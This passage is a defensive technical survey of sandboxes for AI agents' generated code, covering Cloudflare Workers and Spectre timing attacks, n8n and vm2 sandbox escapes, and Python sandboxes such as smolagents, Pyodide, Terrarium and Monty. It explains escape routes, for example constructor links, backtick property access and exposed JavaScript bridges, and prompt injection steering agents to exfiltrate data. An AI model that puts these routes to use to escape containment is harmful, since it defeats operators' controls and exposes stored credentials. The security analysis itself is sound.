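It can also add a password or API key just before the request leaves, which is called *credential injection*. The generated program never has the key, so it cannot print it or send it to an attacker. But its requests still carry the key's permissions. If the key permits deleting customer records and the parent forwards every request, a hijacked program can delete those records.

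Varda and colleagues therefore recommend passing in narrow objects when a program does not need ordinary web requests. Filtering web requests requires interpreting each one correctly to decide whether it is safe, and a request has many headers and parameters that could affect its meaning. An object whose only method lists meetings is easier to secure because, as with the comparisons-only parser for hotel searches, there is no way to express the dangerous request, in this case deleting a meeting.

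Varda and colleagues at Cloudflare say that isolates start about 100 times faster than a typical container and use memory 10 to 100 times more efficiently, at a few megabytes each. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells. If they are roughly right, they matter for security as well as cost, because an operator can create a sandbox for each task and discard it afterwards. When containers start slowly, operators are tempted to reuse one sandbox for several tasks, and a compromised program could then affect later tasks.

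Some of this speed comes from running a new Worker close to its parent, usually on the same machine and even on the same thread. So the key that credential injection keeps out of the sandbox may be in the same process as the hijacked program, separated from it only by V8 and Cloudflare's additional protections.

### Why Cloudflare froze the clock

*Spectre* is a family of attacks that can cross such a boundary without a bug in V8. The attacks exploit the way processors save time by predicting the outcome of a check, such as whether a value has the expected type, and working ahead before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast store for recently used data.

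An attacker can make the processor work ahead on data that the attacker's program isn't allowed to read. The program never receives the result, but what the processor leaves in the cache can depend on a secret bit. The program then times a read of a suitable piece of its own data. A fast read means the data was already in the cache, so the timing reveals whether the bit was a one or a zero. By repeating this, the attacker can copy a password or key bit by bit.

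The difference between a fast and a slow read is only a few nanoseconds, so the attacker needs a precise clock. In Workers, `Date.now()` and `performance.now()` return the time of the last input or output, such as the arrival of a network message. A program that checks the time before and after a million-iteration loop gets the same value twice. The illicit read can still happen, but the program cannot directly measure its effect.

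Threads would provide another clock, because one thread could keep incrementing a number in shared memory while another read it to measure time. Cloudflare therefore provides neither threads nor shared memory. Even when two Workers handle the same request, they run one at a time on the same thread.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020) dates the frozen clock to mid-2017, before the company knew about Spectre. Its engineers were worried about timing leaks in general, much like the changes in a machine's speed that Lampson had described in 1973. Most customers' programs don't need precise timing. Varda points out that the platform already includes the software that needs it, such as a memory manager or a threading library. Browsers cannot make the same change because existing websites depend on clocks and concurrency.

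Cloudflare has not brought threads back either, though developers want compatibility. Since March 2026, Workers that use Node.js features have had a `worker_threads` module by default, but Cloudflare describes it as a stub, which lets packages import the module without providing everything it normally does.

### Time from outside

Cloudflare knew early on that a frozen clock was not a complete defence. A Worker exchanges messages with other computers, which can record when its messages arrive. Network delays make this timing much less precise, but an attacker can repeat the measurements and use statistics to remove much of the noise.

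In 2019 Google's V8 team concluded that restricting timers was useless against Spectre, and Chrome was moving each website into its own process. Cloudflare could not practically run a separate process for every Worker, so it tried to make attacks too slow to be worthwhile. Its engineers reasoned that a slower attack gives the defender time for measures such as detecting unusual behaviour or restarting the runtime to move secrets to new places in memory. In 2020 the company reported that it had failed to develop a remote attack that worked in production, even with help from leading Spectre researchers.

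Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) describes a working attack that Cloudflare developed with Graz University of Technology in 2019 and early 2020. The attack leaked 120 bits an hour, so a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over two hours. The conditions were ideal for the attacker. The "remote" timer was on the same machine, which was doing no other work, and the attack only had to read some forbidden bits, without first finding a particular secret. Cloudflare thought the attack would be too slow to matter in practice but built another defence anyway.

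One Cloudflare defence against Spectre monitors the processor's counters for signs of an attack, such as an unusual number of wrong guesses about which code will run next. It moves a suspicious Worker into a separate process, where the operating system's protections apply. A harmless Worker keeps running there, so a false alarm causes little disruption. Cloudflare found only about 20 false alarms among many thousands of Workers, and the system caught every Spectre attack in its tests.

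*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, 2026) describes an attack that Cloudflare's detection did not catch. In research on Cloudflare's production servers in 2024 and early 2025, Schwarzl and Pedersen used a clock outside the Worker to leak up to 12 bits a second with more than 99% accuracy. They attacked only Workers they controlled, and recovered a login token they had planted in one of them.

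Twelve bits a second is 43,200 bits an hour, or 360 times the earlier rate. At that speed, an attacker who had found a 256-bit key in memory could read it in about 21 seconds. The comparison if anything understates the change, because the slower attack had an idle machine and a nearby timer, while the faster one ran amid real traffic. The clock inside Workers was frozen throughout, but removing it had lost much of its effect because attackers had learned to get more information from an imprecise clock elsewhere.

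For agents, this makes the network setting more important. A generated program with `globalOutbound` set to `null` cannot contact an outside clock directly, and a program that runs only once has less time for repeated measurements. An attacker might still get some timing information from the objects the parent passes in, or from how long the program takes to answer. These would probably be worse clocks than a direct connection, although Schwarzl and Pedersen did not test this arrangement.

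### Repairs and remaining gaps

Schwarzl and Pedersen report that the protections now in production stop the attack they demonstrated. In September 2025, Cloudflare began using memory protection keys to separate isolates as well as threads. Each isolate's heap, which stores its JavaScript objects, receives a key, and the processor prevents code using a different key from accessing that heap. This blocks the simple cross-isolate reads the attack relied on.

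The processor has only a few keys, however. Corry and Gupta count about 12 available for isolates, while a process may hold thousands of isolates. If Cloudflare assigns keys at random, an attempt to read another isolate's heap has an 11 in 12 chance of hitting a different key and triggering an alarm. Cloudflare can do better against attackers who corrupt memory inside their own isolate and try to reach beyond it, because it arranges the keys so that no other region within reach has the same key as that isolate. Corry and Gupta assume that such attackers cannot run arbitrary machine code, which would let them turn the keys off. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that the keys do not fully protect against Spectre.

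Cloudflare also adopted the V8 Sandbox, which confines a program's objects to a fixed region of memory. V8 normally locates some data by its full address, which an attacker can change to point anywhere in the process. Inside the sandbox, V8 instead stores the data's distance from the start of the region, so a corrupted value still points inside the region. The attack's method of reading memory no longer works, because it relied on full addresses that some objects still contained before this change. Schwarzl and Pedersen warn that other forms of Spectre may still be able to read outside the region.

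The detector moved a suspicious Worker only after its current run finished, and some runs last for hours, so an attack could end before the detector acted. The attack's heavy network traffic also made it look like an ordinary Worker busy communicating. Cloudflare changed the detector to handle long-running and network-heavy programs. It is also investigating whether to treat repeated contact with an outside clock as a warning sign. It cannot forbid that contact, because communicating with other computers is much of what customers use Workers for.

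Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years. This is somewhat reassuring, since the attack took considerable expertise and produced unusual traffic patterns that an investigator could look for. But the company's detector had missed its own researchers' attack, and Schwarzl and Pedersen do not say what other evidence they checked.

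## n8n and Node.js: hiding dangerous functions inside a shared runtime

Cloudflare controls the runtime that its customers' programs use, so it could leave `eval` out. n8n, a platform for automating office work, could not do the same because, until 2026, it normally ran users' code inside its own Node.js process. That process needs to open files, load libraries and generate code, so removing these capabilities would have broken n8n itself. n8n tried to hide them from users' code instead, but researchers kept finding the hidden functions, and n8n eventually moved users' code into a separate isolate.

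Companies use n8n to connect services to one another and to AI agents. A workflow consists of steps called nodes, and most fields in a node accept an *expression*, a piece of JavaScript between double braces. For example, `{{ $json.email.toLowerCase() }}` converts an email address from the previous step to lower case. The n8n server evaluates the expressions each time the workflow runs. The same server stores the credentials for every connected service, often including keys for AI providers.

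### How n8n rewrote expressions

*n8n Sandbox Escape* (Cohen, 2026) describes the several stages of the original sandbox. n8n first limited which global names an expression could use. It allowed `Math` and `Array`, but not `eval`, `Function` or `require`, which loads Node's modules. It then parsed the expression into a *syntax tree*, a data structure that represents the parts of the code and how they fit together.

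A checker went through the tree and refused `constructor` and several similar property names. Hiding the name `Function` does not remove the function, because every JavaScript function has a `constructor` property that leads to `Function`, much as Python's links between values and classes led to dangerous functions in Semantic Kernel. If an expression kept a property's name in a variable, the checker couldn't know the name in advance, so it inserted code to test the name when the expression ran. It also rewrote some functions so that `this` could not give them Node's global object. Finally, n8n turned the tree back into JavaScript and ran it.

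This design generates code dynamically for every expression and relies on the checker to recognise anything harmful. The main flaws made public between December 2025 and September 2026 show several ways it failed.

| Made public | Flaw | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | too little isolation between expressions and Node.js |
| 27 January 2026 | CVE-2026-1470 | the checker overlooked an outdated statement |
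| 4 February 2026 | CVE-2026-25049 | the checker overlooked other syntax, and an object led outside the sandbox |
| 22 July 2026 | GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m | arrow functions bypassed the sandbox |
| 22 July 2026 | GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh | the new engine leaked an object from the host |
| 8 September 2026 | CVE-2026-86083 | n8n generated code after an expression could change a function it relied on |
| 8 September 2026 | CVE-2026-86076 | an expression could replace the check itself |

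Exploiting any of these required an account that could create or edit workflows. Attackers used at least one, CVE-2025-68613, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of exploited flaws on 11 March 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613*, almost twelve weeks after the flaw became public. NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* lists affected versions going back to 0.211.0. n8n's fix left the basic design in place. It added "additional safeguards to restrict expression evaluation", according to the advisory copied in Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection*.

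### Syntax the checker overlooked

Two days after that first flaw became public, researchers at Pillar Security reported another way out. It began with the fact that JavaScript has several ways to read the same property:

```javascript
user.name
user["name"]
user[`name`]
user[field]    // the variable field contains "name"
```

The checker handled the first, second and fourth forms but not the third, because the parser represents text in backticks as a different kind of element. The checker also rewrote `this` in traditional functions but not in arrow functions, a shorter syntax added to JavaScript later.

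n8n closed the backtick gap on 23 December. On Christmas Eve the researchers got past the repair by passing a forbidden property name to a standard JavaScript function, which then changed the property for them. The checker examined property access but not the arguments of function calls, so it treated the name as harmless text. Cohen concludes that the first repair had corrected one symptom of a checker that did not cover the whole language.

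The researchers helped n8n write a broader fix, which Cohen says was released in version 2.4.0 in January. However, n8n's *Security Advisory* on these additional exploits lists 2.4.5 and 2.5.2 as the fixed versions, so anyone on 2.4.0 needed to upgrade again. NVD's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) gives 4 February as the date of the public record.

By then the security company JFrog had published CVE-2026-1470, which it rated 9.9 out of 10 in *n8n Expression Node RCE* (2026). SecurityWeek explains that this time the checker had overlooked a statement that is discouraged in JavaScript but that n8n's parser still accepted. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, points out that the flaw had remained after n8n's earlier work to strengthen the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) records another escape through expressions on 25 February. In July, seven months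 after Pillar's report, GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026) listed another escape through arrow functions.

An allowlist of syntax would have helped with some of these. Microsoft's fix for Semantic Kernel accepts only approved kinds of syntax element, and a similar checker in n8n would have rejected the outdated statement even if nobody had thought to ban it. But n8n's users write small programs in these fields, with function calls and arrow functions, so the allowlist would have had to permit much of the language that attackers were using.

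### An object that led outside

In the second half of their attack, Pillar's researchers changed the forbidden property they had reached, which controls how V8 formats errors. This made V8 pass objects describing the functions then running to their code. One of these objects led to Node's real global object, outside the sandbox.

From there, the code could start programs and read the server's encryption key, which was enough to decrypt every stored credential. An attacker could also have changed the AI provider addresses in n8n's configuration and copied every prompt on its way to the model, while workflows appeared to run normally. Cohen found that the flaw also worked on n8n's own cloud service, where it exposed the addresses of internal services. n8n limited the damage there by blocking access to the cloud provider's metadata and running the process without administrator rights.

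Node's functions for starting programs were already compiled and present in the process, so the attacker only had to find a path to them. The attack never called `eval`, so removing dynamic code generation from the expressions would not have stopped it.

### Checks at the wrong moment

The two flaws from September 2026 are different because they could be exploited even if the checker missed no dangerous operation in the final code. In CVE-2026-86083, the older expression engine used the built-in function `JSON.stringify` to quote values safely when it generated code. Microsoft added the same kind of protection to Semantic Kernel's hotel search. But Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) explains that an expression could replace the built-in function with its own version. n8n called the function after users' expressions had run, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* points out, so the replacement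 could put an attacker's code into whatever n8n generated next.

A program can avoid this mistake by saving a private reference to the function before any untrusted code runs. It can also freeze the built-in objects, as Hardened JavaScript does.

CVE-2026-86076 let an expression replace the run-time test for forbidden property names. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) attributes this to the generated code looking up the test through an object that the expression could influence. In both cases the protection ran in the same runtime as the code it was supposed to restrict, as PandasAI's filter did.

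n8n made a related mistake in its file access. The Hacker News (2026) lists it among eleven other flaws that n8n announced alongside CVE-2026-25049. It was a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw, in which a program approves something, such as a file path, and uses it later, leaving an interval in which an attacker can change what the approval applies to.

### Moving expressions into an isolate

n8n had begun to separate users' code from its server before most of these reports. Version 2.0, whose stable release n8n scheduled for 15 December 2025, moved the Code node, where users write longer programs, into separate processes called task runners. By default these run in a secure mode that does not allow text to become code. The change broke one of n8n's own functions, `$evaluateExpression()`, because expressions are text that n8n has to turn into code. n8n told users to move such expressions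 out of the Code node. Expressions in ordinary fields continued to work, and continued to run inside the server.

n8n built a new engine for running expressions. According to a copy of its documentation from May 2026, in Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*, the engine runs each expression in its own V8 isolate, limited to 128 megabytes of memory and five seconds of running time. The isolate contains no functions for opening files or starting programs. It initially receives only an outline of the workflow's data, such as field names and the lengths of lists, and requests each value from the server when an expression needs it. n8n kept the old checker as an additional layer.

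The isolate makes gaps in the syntax checker much less serious. An expression that gets past the checker can reach everything in its isolate, but Node's functions are not there. To reach them, an attacker needs a second flaw, either in V8 or in the code that carries data between the isolate and the server.

In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) recorded a flaw of that second kind, in which an expression could get a reference to one of the server's built-in objects by reading a list element. An attacker could then damage objects throughout the server and stop it from working. This is less serious than running programs on the server, but it came from the same kind of leak as Pillar's attack.

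The security company Endor Labs also found a serious flaw in isolated-vm, the open-source library that n8n uses to create its isolates. The researchers write that they "broke the code that carries data into" V8's isolate, not the isolate itself. The download function created the same weakness in Semantic Kernel's cloud sandbox.

Operators got conflicting advice for a while. For the July leak, the advisory copied in Corgea's *n8n* suggested turning off the new engine if possible. For CVE-2026-65591, a flaw in the old engine, Corgea's workaround is to switch to the new one. An operator who had to choose would have done better with the new engine, because the July leak could only disrupt the server, while the old engine's flaw let an attacker run code on it, as NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* confirms.

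n8n made that choice for everyone in version 2.35.0. n8n's *Expression engine* now lists the isolate, which it calls `vm`, as the default on the server. Operators can instead choose QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that n8n compiles to WebAssembly, or return to the old engine, which n8n plans to deprecate. CVE-2026-86083 did not affect the isolate. The workflow editor still uses the old engine by default to preview expressions in the user's browser, although n8n strongly recommends QuickJS there too. An escape in the editor cannot directly start programs on the server, but it can act with the permissions of whichever user opened the workflow.

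### Node's vm module and its switch for eval

n8n's `vm` engine has a misleading name, because Node.js has its own module called `vm`, which works differently. Node's module creates a *context*, a fresh set of global objects in which a program can run. The program sees its own `Array`, `Object` and `Function`, and none of the variables of the surrounding application. However, the context shares a heap with that application. An isolate has a separate heap, so code must copy data into it or pass messages, whereas an application can hand one of its own objects directly to a program in another context.

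Node also lets an application switch off dynamic code generation when it creates a context. In the `codeGeneration` option, the `strings` setting controls `eval` and the function constructors, and the `wasm` setting controls WebAssembly compilation.

```javascript
const vm = require("node:vm");

const context = vm.createContext(Object.create(null), {
  codeGeneration: { strings: false, wasm: false },
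});

vm.runInContext("2 + 3", context);           // returns 5
vm.runInContext("eval('2 + 3')", context);   // throws an error
```

The application can still submit programs to the context as text, but a program inside the context cannot run text as code. A harness can therefore run model-written code without giving it `eval`, while the harness's own libraries keep `eval`.

This switch is much harder to bypass than n8n's method of hiding names. To hide `Function`, n8n had to block every path that might lead to it, including paths not yet added to JavaScript. With the switch, a program can reach the constructor by any path, but V8 blocks the conversion of text into code, so backticks and arrow functions make no difference. The ban in Cloudflare's Workers is hard to bypass for the same reason.

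The switch applies only to its own context. Every context has its own `Function` constructor, and the application's constructor can still turn text into code. If the application passes one of its own objects into the restricted context, a program there may be able to follow the object's `constructor` links to the application's `Function`. Code created with that constructor runs in the application's context, where the ban does not apply and all of Node's functions are within reach. Sometimes the leaked object leads directly to those functions, as in n8n, so the attacker doesn't need to create any code.

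Node's documentation warns developers against using `vm` as a security mechanism because code inside it shares a heap with the host application. The maintainers of vm2, a library built on the module, demonstrate the problem with one line of JavaScript that reaches the host's objects from a plain `vm` context and shuts down the application.

### MetaMCP's sandbox for tool calls

MetaMCP, an open-source program that connects a model to several MCP servers, runs model-written programs in Node's `vm`. One program can make several tool calls, as in Cloudflare's Code Mode. MetaMCP's *V8 Sandbox* lists 15 protections. MetaMCP turns off both `codeGeneration` settings and starts the context from an empty object. It then adds an allowlist of ordinary functions, with none for files, the network or starting programs. It also replaces the error-formatting feature that Pillar's researchers exploited in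 n8n.

Freezing the object from which all functions inherit seems to protect less than MetaMCP claims. MetaMCP says the freeze blocks escapes through `constructor` links, but it only prevents programs from changing the object's properties. Programs can still read those properties and follow the links. Inside the context, the links lead to a constructor that the `codeGeneration` setting has already disabled, so the freeze is not needed there. It would not stop a program that followed the links from one of the application's own functions.

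The application has to provide some functions so the program can call tools. MetaMCP adds a `servers` object for tool calls, a function that pauses the program and a console for output. Its description does not specify whether it creates these inside the context or how it treats the results that tools return. If any of these objects or results still has a link to the host, the other protections may not matter. The provided functions and objects are also the part of the sandbox most likely to change as developers add features.

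Even without a leak, a compromised program can call any server that the user or model has connected, with any arguments, for up to two minutes. MetaMCP's example sends a query to a database. A program that follows a prompt injection could use the same function to copy the database and send it to another connected server. Limits on code size and output reduce accidents, but they do not distinguish one database query from another.

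### The record of vm2

vm2 has tried for longer than n8n or MetaMCP to make Node's `vm` safe for untrusted code. It places a *proxy*, an object that intercepts every operation, between the program and each host object it can use. The proxy is supposed to ensure that whatever the program reads through it is also wrapped, so that the program never holds a real host object.

For years, vm2's approach seemed to work. *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (2023), by the security company Semgrep, counts no advisories in the library's first eight years and then eight in a single year, almost all of them escapes. The early lack of advisories probably had more to do with how few people were looking than with the library's safety. The maintainers declared the project discontinued in July 2023. In the notice in npm's *vm2*, they told users that the library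 had critical security issues and suggested moving to isolated-vm. Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* compares the maintainers' continuing repairs to a game of whack-a-mole.

In October 2025, vm2 released version 3.10.0, its first release since May 2023 according to the history in Snyk's *vm2*. About a month later, Snyk listed no known security issues. A critical sandbox escape soon followed. heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* describes it as a way to bypass the filtering of values from promises, the objects JavaScript uses for results that arrive later. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* now lists more than 40 flaws for 2026.

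That count somewhat overstates the problem. Some of the flaws only crash the application, and many apply only if an operator has allowed the program to load powerful Node modules. The increase may also reflect more thorough searching. Still, several escapes worked with the default settings, and their causes are similar to those in n8n.

Many of the flaws involved a host object that the proxies had failed to wrap. For instance, an error reported by host code can contain a reference to its cause. vm2 wrapped some of these references but did not wrap a property added to JavaScript in 2022. The maintainers fixed this, but researchers then found at least two ways around the fix. Another 2026 flaw bypassed a fix from 2023, which rejected an unsafe combination of settings when the operator wrote it out in full but accepted it when one setting was missing.

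Other flaws appeared because Node.js had changed, so an operator could lose protection by installing a routine Node update, even if the sandbox stayed the same. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) concerns a kind of error object in Node 24, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes an escape through WebAssembly that worked only in Node 25. A change to promises in Node 26 made another escape possible. vm2 also kept a list of modules that programs could not load, but the list fell out of date as Node added modules or gave existing ones second names. One version omitted the module that starts other programs.

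Disabling code generation would have helped in a few of these cases. vm2 can block string evaluation and WebAssembly compilation through its `eval` and `wasm` options, but it allows both by default. With `wasm` off, an attacker could not have compiled the module that the Node 25 escape presumably needed. Most of the other escapes relied on leaked objects, which these options do not affect.

The maintainers of vm2 now warn in their README, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *vm2*, that people will find new bypasses, and they recommend stronger isolation for completely untrusted code. One alternative, isolated-vm, receives only maintenance, and the README notes that its users must update V8 manually, whereas Cloudflare does this for its customers. Endor Labs counts more than a million downloads of isolated-vm a week, so many applications depend on someone making these updates.

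### When the authors are semi-trusted

The README also makes a case for keeping vm2 in some applications. A program in the same process can call the application's functions immediately and use its objects without copying them. vm2 suits internal tools and plug-ins from authors the operator has vetted, if the operator also restricts network and file access and installs updates promptly. Such authors are more likely to write a script that deletes the wrong file or loops forever than to spend days looking for an escape. A sandbox that hides dangerous functions and limits running time can prevent much of that damage.

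n8n appears to fit this description, since the people who write expressions are usually employees with accounts. Its advisories repeatedly advise operators to give editing rights only to fully trusted users. But if every editor is fully trusted, the sandbox has little left to do, and if some are not, an escape gives them every credential on the server. The security company SonicWall stresses that an account with few privileges was enough to create a workflow for such an attack. A stolen password for one of these accounts would have served equally well.

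Even workflows built by trusted authors can contain content from untrusted sources. Companies import workflow templates written by strangers, as Cohen points out. OSV's *CVE-2026-27493* describes a flaw in n8n's web forms that let a visitor without an account submit an answer that n8n evaluated as an expression. The flaw required a workflow that displayed the visitor's answer in a particular way. Combined with a sandbox escape, it could let an outsider run programs on the server even if every author was honest.

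A model's programs are a poor fit for semi-trust for the same reason. The model may usually write harmless code, but after a prompt injection, whoever wrote the web page or email it has just read controls what the code does. An operator can vet a plug-in developer once and reasonably trust the next version, but a model's next program may depend on a stranger's text.

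## Python for agents: from stripped interpreters to small ones

Python developers tried to hide dangerous functions inside a shared runtime years before n8n did, with no more success. A Python program can reach most objects through other objects, so removing a name rarely removes access to the object it refers to. Agent developers have tried to avoid the problem by compiling all of Python to WebAssembly, or by writing a new interpreter that has no file or network functions.

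### Names and objects

In Python, a name is only a label for an object, so deleting the name leaves the object in place as long as anything else refers to it.

```python
import builtins

helpers = {"reader": open}
del builtins.open

open("notes.txt")                # fails because the name is gone
helpers["reader"]("notes.txt")   # still opens the file
```

The second reference is easy to see here, but an ordinary Python process contains many that nobody wrote down. The standard `io` module has its own name for `open`. Other references come from the links between values and classes that the Semantic Kernel attack used, and every function written in Python also gives access to its module's global names. Debuggers and testing tools depend on these links, so an operator can't remove them without breaking ordinary software. The operator can only try to block every piece of syntax, built-in function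 and library routine that follows them.

### The pysandbox project

Victor Stinner, a core developer of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, spent three years trying to build a Python sandbox. He described the attempt in a mailing-list post to his fellow developers, *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013). In 2010 a developer called Tav had written a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code, and had challenged the core developers to break it. They soon did, but Stinner thought the idea was worth continuing and released pysandbox 1.0 that June. It ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace. It used an allowlist for built-in functions but a blocklist for object attributes (*Python jails*, 2011). Stinner also connected pysandbox to a chat bot on a French Python channel, where people mostly used it to look for ways out of the sandbox.

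They found one within three months. Untrusted code could alter the dictionary where CPython looks up built-in functions, and so change functions the sandbox relied on. n8n made much the same mistake sixteen years later. Stinner wanted to replace the dictionary with a safer type of object, but CPython accepted only a real dictionary, so he blocked the ordinary operations for removing entries. Someone then found another method that could alter the dictionary.

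In the autumn of 2013, participants in a security challenge found two more flaws in pysandbox in less than a day. The first used `compile`, which turns text into code without running it. Python's report of a syntax error includes the offending line, and a program could use this to read any file on the disk one line at a time, even though pysandbox had blocked `open`. The second used the traceback, the record of running functions that Python attaches to an error. The traceback led back to the trusted part of the program, as V8's equivalent later did in n8n.

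Stinner fixed both flaws, but he took the one in `compile` as proof that a sandbox inside CPython could not work. `compile` had given access to files even though it was an unrelated function, and any other function might do the same, so an auditor would have had to check the whole interpreter. Two of its source directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C.

He also complained about usability. Sandboxed programs could no longer delete a dictionary entry, and applications could not pass them ordinary objects. He judged pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. He considered every protection necessary for a secure sandbox, so users could not switch any off to get features back. These limits would hinder an agent even more than a human programmer, since a model writes ordinary Python and would keep running into the missing features.

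Stinner had hoped to make pysandbox part of CPython, but he now advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. In reply, Coghlan (2013) wrote that he trusted only mechanisms provided by the platform, and that even Lua, a much smaller language, was hard to secure inside a process. D'Aprano (2013) asked whether someone should write an independent Python designed for sandboxing from the beginning.

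### RestrictedPython's narrower promise

RestrictedPython is older than pysandbox, and its maintainers still release new versions. Web frameworks and content-management systems use it to run scripts that their users add through a browser. The application passes each script to RestrictedPython instead of Python's own `compile`. RestrictedPython rejects scripts that use language features outside its subset and compiles the rest to ordinary bytecode, which CPython executes.

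The application then runs the bytecode with `exec` or `eval` and supplies a reduced set of built-in functions. It can also supply *guards*, its own functions that control whether the script may read or change an attribute or import a module. Deleting `exec` and `eval` from such an application would therefore disable the mechanism that restricts its users.

RestrictedPython's maintainers describe it as a tool for defining a trusted environment in which to run untrusted code, and "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". They warn in the documentation that the compiling step is not enough on its own, because the compiled script can still call libraries. Much of the security depends on the application's developer, who writes the guards and chooses which objects to pass in. If one permitted function returns an object with access to files, the script has that access too.

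### The local executor in smolagents

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for agents that act by writing Python. Its default executor interprets the model's program itself instead of passing it to CPython. According to the *smolagents documentation*, it parses the program into a syntax tree and carries out the tree one operation at a time, refusing imports that are not on an allowlist. It is the same kind of interpreter as the five-line one described earlier, but larger.

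However, this interpreter is itself a Python program, and the values it works on are ordinary CPython objects with all their links to other objects, so it has to check each operation that might follow a link. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes an escape from version 1.14.0 that used allowlisted modules and functions, and GitLab gives 1.17.0 as the fixed version. In September 2025, JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* reported another escape, which affected versions before 1.21.0. The executor had not fully checked Python's special attributes, which have double underscores around their names. An attacker needed a prompt injection to make the agent write the harmful program.

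Other agent frameworks have had similar trouble. According to GitLab's *PraisonAI* (2026), PraisonAI advertised three layers of defence for its code tool but enabled only two by default. One of them searched the program's source for forbidden attribute names. A program could evade this search by assembling a name at run time and passing it to CPython's text-formatting routine, which read the attribute from C code that the checker did not examine. Stinner had warned about features of this kind more than twelve years earlier.

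Users can also weaken the smolagents executor by adding to its list of permitted imports. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI agents a hidden risk in insecure smolagents CodeAgent usage* advises against this. It recommends limiting generated code to tasks such as arithmetic, text handling and tool calls, and writing a constrained tool for anything that needs a database or the internet.

Hugging Face has called the local executor "a first layer of security" and warned that no solution will be completely safe. Its reference page, *Python code executors*, lists the local executor as one of several and describes the choice between them as critical for security. "A first layer" is a fair description. The checker can stop a model's careless `import`, but the two CVEs suggest that an operator should not rely on it against an attacker.

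### Python inside WebAssembly

Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly, so it runs in browsers and in JavaScript runtimes such as Node.js. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory, and the engine stops it from reading or writing anywhere else. It can affect the outside only through functions that the surrounding JavaScript passes in. Python code that follows the interpreter's internal links can reach more of the interpreter, but none of the host's objects. Nobody has to decide which links are dangerous, so most of Stinner's difficulties disappear.

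Pyodide also includes a bridge to JavaScript, because people who use Python in a web page usually want it to change the page. Python code can import a module called `js` to use JavaScript's global objects.

Pydantic, the company behind a popular Python library for validating data, used Pyodide in mcp-run-python, a tool server that ran model-written Python. The server left Pyodide's bridge between Python and JavaScript open. OSV's *MCP Run Python has a Sandbox Escape & Server Takeover Vulnerability* (2026) explains that any Python program could therefore alter the JavaScript environment around it, which included the tool server itself. An attacker could replace the server's file-reading tool with one that also sent the files elsewhere, while the server appeared to work normally. The agent may then trust the altered tool with data that the sandboxed program never had.

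WebAssembly's memory boundary held. The attacker did not need to read or write outside Python's block of memory, because the bridge, a documented feature, carried out the request. OSV suggests that users choose either a container or a restricted WebAssembly environment with the bridge disabled, and the second option would keep the memory boundary.

A second advisory, OSV's *MCP Run Python Deno Sandbox Misconfiguration Allows SSRF Attacks via Localhost Access*, concerns the layer outside Pyodide. The server ran on Deno, a JavaScript runtime that refuses network access unless the operator grants it. mcp-run-python requested access to the host's own local network address, so Python code could send requests to databases and other services on the same machine. JFrog's *mcp-run-python lack of isolation MCP takeover* (2026) rates the open bridge, which JFrog's researchers found, as medium severity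 (5.8). Pydantic had already archived the project and was unlikely to fix it, so users had to switch to something else.

Terrarium, a sandbox from the AI company Cohere, failed even though its developers had tried to limit the bridge by giving Python only a small set of JavaScript objects. One was a stand-in for `document`, the object that represents a web page. According to CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), the developers created the stand-in as an ordinary JavaScript object, which inherits from a base object shared by the whole program. Python code could follow that inheritance to the function constructor, and from there reach Node's internals.

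The attacker could then run commands as the administrator of the container running Node. The container still separated the attacker from the rest of the machine, but CERT/CC warns that the attacker could reach other services on its network. An object created without a prototype, like the one MetaMCP builds its context from, would not have had the inherited link.

This attack did turn text into code, in the host's JavaScript. V8 can disable that conversion for a whole Node process, which might have blocked the reported route if Pyodide and the server's own libraries could work without the conversion. But the leaked object would have remained, and in n8n an attacker could reach Node's functions through such an object without generating any new code.

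CERT/CC names version 1.0.1 as the patched and final release, but CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* record lists it as affected. CERT/CC's note is probably more reliable, because it is slightly newer and describes the patch. However, Cohere has archived the project and will not fix anything found later.

### Monty starts with nothing

Pydantic took a different approach with Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python, written from scratch in Rust. It is close to what D'Aprano had asked about in 2013. Monty reads a program with an existing parser and runs it on its own virtual machine. It contains no part of CPython, and docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21* also rules out C libraries and calls to native code. (The research system CaMeL has its own Python interpreter too, mainly to keep track of where data came from.)

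Pydantic's *Security Model* describes Monty as having no ambient authority, apart from a clock and a source of random numbers. Monty has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. When a program needs something outside the virtual machine, the machine pauses and sends a description of the request to the host, which determines the response. This example counts the meetings in a calendar.

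```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

def read_meetings(person):
    return calendar.meetings_for(person)   # runs on the host

with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        count = session.feed_run(
            "len(read_meetings('Alice'))",
            external_lookup={"read_meetings": read_meetings},
        )
```

The text passed to `feed_run` is the model's program. Monty does not define `read_meetings`, so it pauses at the call and sends the host the function's name and the argument `'Alice'`. The host finds the function in `external_lookup`, runs it with the host's full authority and returns the list. Monty then counts the items. The model's program never holds the calendar object or the Python function that reads it.

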